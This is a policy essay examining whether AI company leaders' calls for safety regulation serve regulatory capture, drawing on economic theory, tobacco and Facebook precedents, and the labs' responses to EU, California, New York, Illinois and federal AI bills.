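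Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a leading company sells 100 units at $10 each and spends $6 on each, for a profit of $400. A new rule adds $1 to its cost per unit and $3 to that of its small rivals, who raise their prices, and the market price goes up to $12. If the leading company still sells 100 units, it now makes 100 × (12 − 7) = $500. Even if it lost a fifth of its sales, it would still make $400. So when the head of an AI company says that a rule would be expensive for their company too, we still need to know what it would cost their rivals.

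Also in 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), introduced the field's best-known analogy in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Parts of the American South banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists wanted the ban for religious reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because the legal shops closed for the day. Politicians could justify voting for it on moral grounds. The two groups did not have to conspire or even meet, and nobody had to lie.

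The head of an AI lab can believe that careless AI development might kill millions of people and also own shares in a company that would gain from the rule he proposes.

### A fixed cost for a large and a small developer

Some costs of obeying a safety law are about the same for every company. Suppose that tests, audits and lawyers cost each developer $10 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), so it would pay about 0.012% of its revenue. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would pay 20%.

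Legislators can spare small companies by applying a law only to companies with revenue above a threshold *T*. A fixed cost *F* then takes at most *F*/*T* of a covered company's revenue. With a $10 million cost and a $500 million threshold, that is at most 2%.

A threshold of computing power gives no such guarantee, because a start-up with little revenue can spend its investors' money on a large training run. Developers measure a run in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nvidia's H100 chip does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs needs about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. The $10 million compliance bill would add about 70% to the cost of that run, but less than 1% to the cost of a run of 10²⁷ FLOPs, which would be about $1.4 billion.

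The table gives the compliance cost as a share of revenue for three companies under four rules. The start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the mid-sized company, with $600 million in revenue, has trained one with 5 × 10²⁵. The figure for Anthropic, 10²⁷, is an assumption.

| Who must comply | Start-up | Mid-sized company | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20% | 1.7% | 0.012% |
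| Models above 10²⁵ FLOPs | 20% | 1.7% | 0.012% |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOPs | 0 | 0 | 0.012% |
| Models above 10²⁵ FLOPs from companies with revenue above $500 million | 0 | 1.7% | 0.012% |

A rule that appears to cover only frontier AI may have the same effect on a start-up as a rule with no exemption.

### Philip Morris and Facebook

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States when Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009. The company and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had both supported FDA regulation for most of that decade. Philip Morris's main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, which critics called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law restricted advertising, which a new brand needs more than a famous one does. It also required FDA permission for new cigarettes unless they were substantially the same as ones on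 sale in February 2007. In 2013, the agency made its first decisions on whether new cigarettes met that test.

This looks like Yandle's coalition, but Philip Morris stood to gain more than an advantage over its rivals. In *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone conclude from the company's internal documents that it also hoped regulation would repair its public image and improve its position in lawsuits. When the regulator became inconvenient, Philip Morris resisted, and in 2015 it joined its rivals in suing the FDA over guidance that could require approval for a new label. But the law could be good for public health as well as for Philip Morris. Health groups got much of what they wanted, including bans on fruit-flavoured cigarettes and on words such as "light".

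In a Washington Post article in March 2019, a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook asked governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He recommended that other countries copy the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied that law's effects on more than 27,000 websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, and they were more likely to drop small suppliers. That made the market for these suppliers 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, Facebook's main business.

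In 2021 Zuckerberg proposed that platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for removing illegal material. Facebook already had such systems. He suggested that the standard could depend on a platform's size, which weakens the suspicion that he wanted to crush small competitors. But in the same year Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week to protest a law that would make it pay publishers.

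Both companies asked for regulation in general but fought particular rules that would cost them money. We can say more about Philip Morris's motives because litigation forced it to make its documents public. Outsiders have no comparable documents for most AI labs.

### The charge against AI leaders

Since 2023, people who publish or invest in open models have accused AI leaders of seeking regulatory capture. In early May of that year, a memo leaked in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. Less than two weeks later, Altman asked the Senate to introduce licensing. Clément Delangue, who ran the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said that requiring a licence to train models would be like requiring one to write code, and thought it would concentrate power in fewer hands.

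In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's image to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and the chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel as the bootleggers. That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source.

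David Sacks has made the accusation most persistently. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said Anthropic exaggerated them for reasons that should concern people. By October 2025 he was calling this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he described the proposals of Amodei and Hassabis as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences in America, and predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China went ahead.

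Sacks became more specific when an Anthropic-written bill circulated in Congress that autumn. On 17 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) covered a post in which he conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". But the bill classed models above 10²⁵ FLOPs as frontier models, and he thought that would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. He criticised the threshold again on 30 November, hours after Amodei published his second essay. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported his argument that leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the bill's figure.

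Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar objection the same day, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thought that rules only labs with large legal teams could afford to follow would let those labs "close the club" behind them. Some people who favor regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

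Most of these critics had commercial interests of their own. Sacks and Andreessen co-founded firms that invest in start-ups, Delangue's company depended on open models, and Meta was giving its models away when LeCun worked there. If a commercial interest were enough to prove Amodei wrong, it would prove these critics wrong too.

### Warnings as marketing

Some critics think the warnings are marketing, because customers who hear that a model could endanger humanity will conclude that it can handle their paperwork. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already had a marketing department, called "existential risk". He thought the timing of Amodei's September essay was "not subtle", because it followed days of alarming news from Anthropic, including the resignation of a researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.

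Doescher (2026) wrote on 2 October, in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, that Anthropic could not afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue kept accelerating.

Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026. It and its founders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A private placement of another $26 billion brought the total to $107.3 billion. The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The price rose by 17% on the first day of trading. Amodei and his colleagues therefore had a large financial stake in what investors thought of the company in the weeks after his September essay.

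Anthropic's finances give Doescher's theory some support. Khaleej Times reported that investors were questioning whether Anthropic could keep growing so fast against stronger competition, and that it earned less revenue per dollar spent on computing in the third quarter. A company in that position would benefit from having fewer competitors.

There is less evidence for the theory that the warnings help sell the product. Khaleej Times attributed Anthropic's growth to demand for its models, particularly its coding agent Claude Code, and programmers can judge a coding agent by using it. Amodei's second essay appeared twelve days after the share sale and announced a delay to the next model, which seems unlikely to excite investors. EconoTimes reported that analysts at Wedbush expected the essay to have little effect on near-term revenue.

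Still, a reputation for caution is also worth money to Anthropic because, by Amodei's own account, it helps with hiring. His essays add to that reputation, which may be deserved.

### Did the warnings come before the companies?

In October 2026, Scott Alexander gave three arguments on his blog Astral Codex Ten against the cynical theories that the warnings are hype, that they distract people from present harms, and that they serve regulatory capture. He called all of these theories "clearly false".

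The first is that experts with no stake in the big labs are just as worried. Alexander cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. In an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace's group, that share was between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded. So "more than half" may be at the upper end, but even 38% would be alarming.

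Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning and now campaign about its dangers. Their co-winner, Yann LeCun, is not worried, and runs a $3 billion AI company. Hinton is not quite an outsider, since he worked at Google for a decade, but he left to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares to do the same when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

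The fear among independent experts is good evidence that the labs did not invent the danger. It is much weaker evidence against regulatory capture. In Yandle's theory, bootleggers benefited from Sunday alcohol bans but could not have got them without sincere Baptists. Similarly, a company that wants protection from competitors can make a stronger case for regulation if independent experts are frightened.

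Alexander also argues that the leaders issued the same warnings before they had AI companies to promote. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence with other safety enthusiasts in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014 and suggested regulatory oversight. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and that governments should regulate it.

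Those men had little to gain from saying so then, so it is hard to believe that they made up their fears for profit. But people who still hold their old fears can also acquire new interests. Musk signed the open letter calling for a six-month halt in March 2023, the same month he set up xAI to compete with OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2015, before he had an AI company, that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Anyone who believes his own lab is one of the good guys will sincerely want rules that favour it.

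The early record also suggests that the leaders did not all think alike. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, suggested a coalition of labs to avert an arms race. Hedley later told the New Yorker that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. In November 2026 Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for a limit on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind in nine years, but Alexander's argument is a weaker defense of him than of Amodei.

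The third argument is that these plots would be "incredibly dumb". This has some merit. A company that only wanted to keep out start-ups could lobby quietly for complicated paperwork, without telling the public that its product might end the world and giving regulators a reason to shut it down. Amodei's warnings have also won him little support from people in power. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. But Philip Morris admitted that its product killed people, asked for regulation, and kept its lead. Regulatory capture also doesn't require a plot. A company may have dozens of sincere ideas for safety rules, and its lobbyists may push hardest for the ones that don't hurt it.

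### Do the thresholds protect small companies?

Anthropic usually answers the charge by saying that the laws it supports exempt smaller developers. In June 2026 Amodei proposed rules only for models above 10²⁵ FLOPs whose developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. His proposal is close to the last row of the table, where the start-up pays nothing. In an X post copied by The Code, a writer speaking for Anthropic said that California's transparency law, SB 53, had a $500 million threshold and that the company had objected to a lower one in an earlier bill. The writer added that Anthropic wants tougher tests for frontier models than for the models behind them, which helps challengers.

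In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". In a post that Hot Air reproduced, Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists were pushing for, and noted that even California and New York had set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOPs.

Who is right depends on whether the October bill kept the company-size test from the June proposal. If it did, an outdated compute threshold does no harm to a start-up with $50 million in revenue. If it did not, Sacks has a good point, which will get stronger as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $14 million now would cost less than $2 million in six years, and the law would apply to companies that nobody today would call frontier labs.

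Even a good threshold would stop protecting a challenger at about the moment it began to threaten the leaders. In the example, it would then pay at most 2% of its revenue, which is a nuisance but hardly a barrier. The approval queue that Sacks predicts would be a bigger problem. A lab with several successful models on sale can wait half a year for approval of the next, but a challenger with a single new product might run out of money. Amodei could answer that charge better by proposing a deadline for the testers than by proposing another exemption.

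### Would Anthropic's own rules slow Anthropic?

Amodei's defenders can also point out that his rules would delay his own company. He wants companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one, and his proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has set itself. Freedom Bunker noted that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. A waiting period hurts a lab more when AI does more of its research, so Anthropic could lose more than a lab that still relies on people.

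Delays could cost a company far more than paperwork. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October. If a delay set back growth at that rate by one month, the company would lose about $10 billion in revenue over the following year, a thousand times the $10 million in the earlier example. That estimate is probably too high, since customers would keep adopting existing models during the delay, but even a tenth of it would be $1 billion.

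As Salop and Scheffman showed, though, the loss matters less if competitors lose as much or more. The Code argued that pacing only the best models hurts the leading labs, because those behind can catch up. That is true for a lab that expects to stay in front, but one that expects a rival to overtake it would gain from a rule that held the rival back. According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. So it is not obvious that a limit on pace would have made Anthropic lose its lead.

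The expected cost of proposing a rule also depends on its chance of becoming law. If a rule would cost a company $5 billion and has a 2% chance of passing, proposing it costs $100 million on average. With a hostile White House and little support elsewhere, Amodei could propose painful rules with little risk of having to obey them soon.

### Karpf's objection does not depend on motive

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, avoids most of this argument because he thinks Amodei is sincere. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". His evidence was that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. (Altman decided to delay OpenAI's.) Karpf also claims that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would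 make rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. He thinks Amodei would revise the proposals if they got in Anthropic's way.

This is a better version of the capture argument than the one about start-ups, because Anthropic's most dangerous competitors are Google and OpenAI, which can easily afford lawyers. A law that copied Anthropic's practices would cost it little and might force the others to reorganise. But Karpf was writing in September, before the November proposals. Those went beyond Anthropic's existing practices, with a waiting period much longer than its own and a government power to block its training runs.

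Karpf's most useful point is that the embedded evaluators will find it hard to stay independent, whether their pay is low or high. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of that while doing similar work beside its staff, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He argues that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy penalties.

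He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. The comparison is good but does not quite support his conclusion, because American law already required public companies like Enron to have their accounts audited. The problem was that Enron chose and paid Andersen, which earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. A law requiring embedded evaluators would therefore not be enough if labs could pick and pay them. In November Amodei suggested that evaluators might come directly from the government, which would meet much of this objection, or from government-licensed private organisations, which might not.

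Karpf would rather the government act than wait for the industry's ideas. He cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who said the commission could already do more to hold AI companies liable for harm. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks, from the other side of politics, also prefers liability to an approval regime. Both would still have to account for a disaster too big for any company to pay for.

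### What a commercial benefit shows about motive

Suppose again that we think there is a 50% chance that a leader is sincere. If a rule would cost their companies a lot, perhaps 40% of sincere leaders would ask for it, but only 10% of insincere ones. The probability that a leader who asks for it is sincere is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. If the rule would make their companies money, perhaps 90% of both groups would ask for it, and the probability would stay at 50%.

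If a rule would help a leader's company, his request for it is poor evidence that he is sincere, but it is not much evidence that he is insincere either. The probability that he is sincere might fall a little below 50% if some sincere leaders kept quiet for fear of looking greedy. Sacks is entitled to disregard Amodei's requests for rules that suit Anthropic. But he would need other evidence to conclude that Amodei doesn't believe in the danger, and Amodei's record since 2013 suggests that he does.

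A rule can benefit the company that asks for it and still be a good rule. Philip Morris gained from a law that health campaigners had wanted for years. The benefit is a reason to examine the details that decide which companies bear the burden, such as the compute and company-size thresholds, how long approval may take and who employs the evaluators. Legislators could change any of these to remove the big labs' advantage without changing the safety requirements for frontier models. A leader who cares mainly about safety should readily accept such changes, so opposing them would be some evidence that the leader cares more about the advantage.

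## What did the companies do when actual laws were proposed?

Lab leaders usually ask for regulation in general terms, but since 2022 legislators in Brussels, Washington and several American states have written actual laws, and the labs have had to respond. A company can want regulation and still dislike the design of a rule or think that a different level of government should make it. A company that wants no binding rules at all can conveniently raise the same objections. What the company does next helps to distinguish the two cases. A company that wants regulation should propose a better design if it dislikes the current one, or press the national government for a rule about as strong if it thinks states should not regulate AI.

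### The EU AI Act, 2022 and 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal classified AI systems mainly by how people use them and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring. Lawmakers then considered treating general-purpose systems like OpenAI's GPT-3 as high risk too. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper arguing against this. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it granted that customers might use GPT-3 in high-risk ways. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed AI as high risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. Time magazine obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests and reported on it in June 2023.

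Microsoft and Google had similarly argued that the duties should fall on companies that put AI to risky uses rather than those that make general models. The European Parliament's June 2023 version gave makers of such models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told Time that it supported this.

On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the Senate to require licences for powerful AI models, Altman said in London that the current draft of the EU's AI Act would be over-regulating. He said OpenAI would try to comply, and would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the Act, compared this to blackmail. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", and it never left. When the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and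 Google had signed the code of practice that helps companies comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

So OpenAI objected to this particular rule, not to binding rules in general. Its argument was reasonable for GPT-3, which could do little harm, and it fits Altman's statement to senators that the models then available did not need licences. It fits less well with his preference, in the same hearing, for regulating models by their capabilities, since OpenAI had told the EU to focus on how models are used.

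### California's SB 1047, 2024

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

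In 2023, Altman asked the Senate to license AI development above a certain scale, set safety standards and require independent audits. California's SB 1047, proposed the next year, had a scale threshold, safety standards and audits but no licence, so it demanded less of OpenAI than Altman had asked for.

OpenAI opposed the bill. On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He thought the federal government should handle frontier safety because it is important for national security, and he did not want "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill. He also pointed out that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it applied to anyone doing business in California. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo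 and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation: "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

Kwon argued that regulation should come from the federal government. But the federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed that summer would not have required the company to do anything. One would have given a permanent legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models only if their developers agreed. The other two were about AI education and researchers' access to computing power.

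Anthropic objected to the design of SB 1047. In July it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and asked him to drop a planned state agency and greatly narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of the changes. On the day Kwon sent his letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. We would expect a company that wanted a better rule to behave this way. But a year before Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken enforcement before harm occurs, Amodei had told the Senate that models should have to pass safety tests before release. In June 2026 he proposed that the government be able to block a release in advance, a much stronger power than the one his company had persuaded Wiener to take out.

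Google and Meta opposed the bill. Meta argued that it would make developers of open models liable for what other people did with them. After the veto, Google thanked Newsom and said it looked forward to working with him and the federal government on safeguards. Musk supported the bill, calling the decision "a tough call" and saying he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years. The bill would have covered xAI too, but xAI was behind its rivals then, so any delay would probably have hurt it less.

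SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which protected start-ups. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, writing that this limit might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could be just as dangerous.

### The attempt to stop state laws, 2025

In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI policy, OpenAI proposed a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector" rather than binding federal rules. This suggests that it did not object only to states regulating frontier AI. OpenAI also asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, arguing that Chinese companies would benefit if American ones had to comply with burdensome state laws. Google asked the federal government in its submission to override state rules on frontier models.

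In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban, which could leave nobody overseeing it. He wanted a national transparency standard, and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies, although no federal law required them to.

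Some of Amodei's critics agreed with him about a national standard but objected to the rest of his argument. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Reason, wrote that the leading state proposals went far beyond transparency and included audits, liability and even criminal penalties. Matthew Mittelsteadt thought that 50 different transparency laws could make models harder to understand. But the ban on state laws came with no federal rules to replace them, so Amodei was choosing between state laws and nothing. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban.

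In 2025, OpenAI in effect opposed any binding rule on frontier safety, whatever it thought in principle. It had told California to leave regulation to the federal government, and then told the federal government that voluntary cooperation would be enough.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It drops SB 1047's requirements for audits and a means of shutting a model down.

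Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It agreed with OpenAI that the federal government was the best place for frontier safety rules, but said that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had written to Newsom, without naming the bill, to suggest that California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, and OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmonising state and federal rules.

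Nathan Calvin of Encode, a tiny non-profit that had supported SB 53, said in October that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena. It demanded documents including his private messages with legislators. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Musk, whom Encode had supported in court, and said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. That would explain a question about Musk's money, but not why OpenAI needed a campaigner's correspondence about a safety bill.

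The companies' positions on SB 53 are weak evidence of whether they sincerely want regulation. The law mostly requires the leading labs to do what Amodei said they were already doing, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting it. OpenAI had little to lose for the same reason, so its reluctance is hard to explain by the burden of complying.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that month that the company had no official position, but he complained that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, answered that it did not apply to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating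 changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the largest fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and called for a federal law. In June 2026, Amodei listed the RAISE Act among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass, but he did not mention Clark's complaints about the stronger version.

### State bills in 2026

In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 people, or did $1 billion of damage, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said the approach focused on reducing serious risks while letting people use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill because it thought developers should not escape liability by publishing reports. Anthropic supported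 another Illinois bill, SB 315, which Amodei describes as a transparency law like those in California and New York.

In California, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had been preparing a rival measure, in January 2026 to propose a ballot measure on child safety in chatbots. So OpenAI was willing to accept some binding state rules, at least for chatbots and for laws it had helped to shape. Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which matching laws in enough large states work much like a national standard. But Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, pointed out that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that wants Congress to override state laws.

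Musk had supported SB 1047, but by then his company xAI was suing Colorado over its 2024 AI Act. The Act was meant to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring, and xAI argued that it violated the company's right to free speech. The US Justice Department also sued. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act in May 2026 with a law based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Musk can consistently want safeguards against catastrophe and dislike rules about discrimination, but xAI went to court without offering a replacement it would accept.

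### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal law can override state laws completely or set a minimum that states may exceed. The choice between the two has become the main dispute in Congress, partly because state legislators have been so active. In 2025 they introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to a count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

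President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Two months later his administration wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring safety plans from large developers (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but then died in the senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June.

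In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft in June 2026 that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. One signatory, Fiefia, later called three years "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

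Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and would require independent audits. The July text would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the signed version of the RAISE Act mainly cover risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, which would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one.

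Each company's view of preemption now:

- **Anthropic** wants a floor. As thezvi quotes him, Amodei wrote on 30 November that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling".
- **OpenAI** wants mandatory national rules, and according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, it endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September. At that point the bill still barred new state duties in the three areas.
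- **Google and Meta** belong to CCIA, a trade group that wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, says that preemption is not an end in itself but a way to get rules that a company can follow in all 50 states, and that conflicting rules hurt small firms most.
- **xAI** has challenged state law in court, as in Colorado.

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption. The worry about conflicting rules is more serious. Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages but limit the personal information it may keep for that purpose. Safety tests for frontier models are much less likely to conflict. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested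 that Congress could avoid most of the problem by making the strongest state protections national.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would still provide strong national audits, so OpenAI's reaction to it should help show whether the company wanted those audits or mainly wanted protection from the states.

### Laws that would meet the leaders' own conditions

Some bills would help create the conditions under which leaders say they would slow down. Amodei said at Davos that American labs could settle the pace among themselves if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China. In 2026 members of Congress tried to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, and Anthropic publicly supported all three. Kasanmascheff wrote in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China* that OpenAI had been reluctant at first, and that Politico found it lobbying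 more quietly on chip limits in October. By 12 November OpenAI had privately told lawmakers that it supported tighter controls, according to Bloomberg's anonymous sources.

Anthropic has worked to get Amodei's condition met, which counts against the idea that he chose one he expected nobody ever to meet. The company may also have a commercial motive, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

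Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a much stricter bill, one that would permanently ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The ban would bind everyone at once. OpenAI's November promise never to build superintelligence at the cost of human control has a similar aim, but Altman and Brockman did not propose a permanent ban.

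### The political money

The largest AI political group is Leading the Future, a super PAC that began in August 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns shares in OpenAI, gave $50 million.

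Leading the Future had received $75.98 million by 14 October 2026, according to the federal filings in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. If all of those gifts went to its main committee, they made up about 99% of its income. It had paid out $52.16 million, including $47 million to other committees, and had $23.82 million left. Its affiliate Think Big spends the money on Democratic candidates, and another affiliate, American Mission, spends it on Republicans. The group claims to have raised $125 million, but that figure covers the whole network, including a non-profit that need not name its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The group has also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

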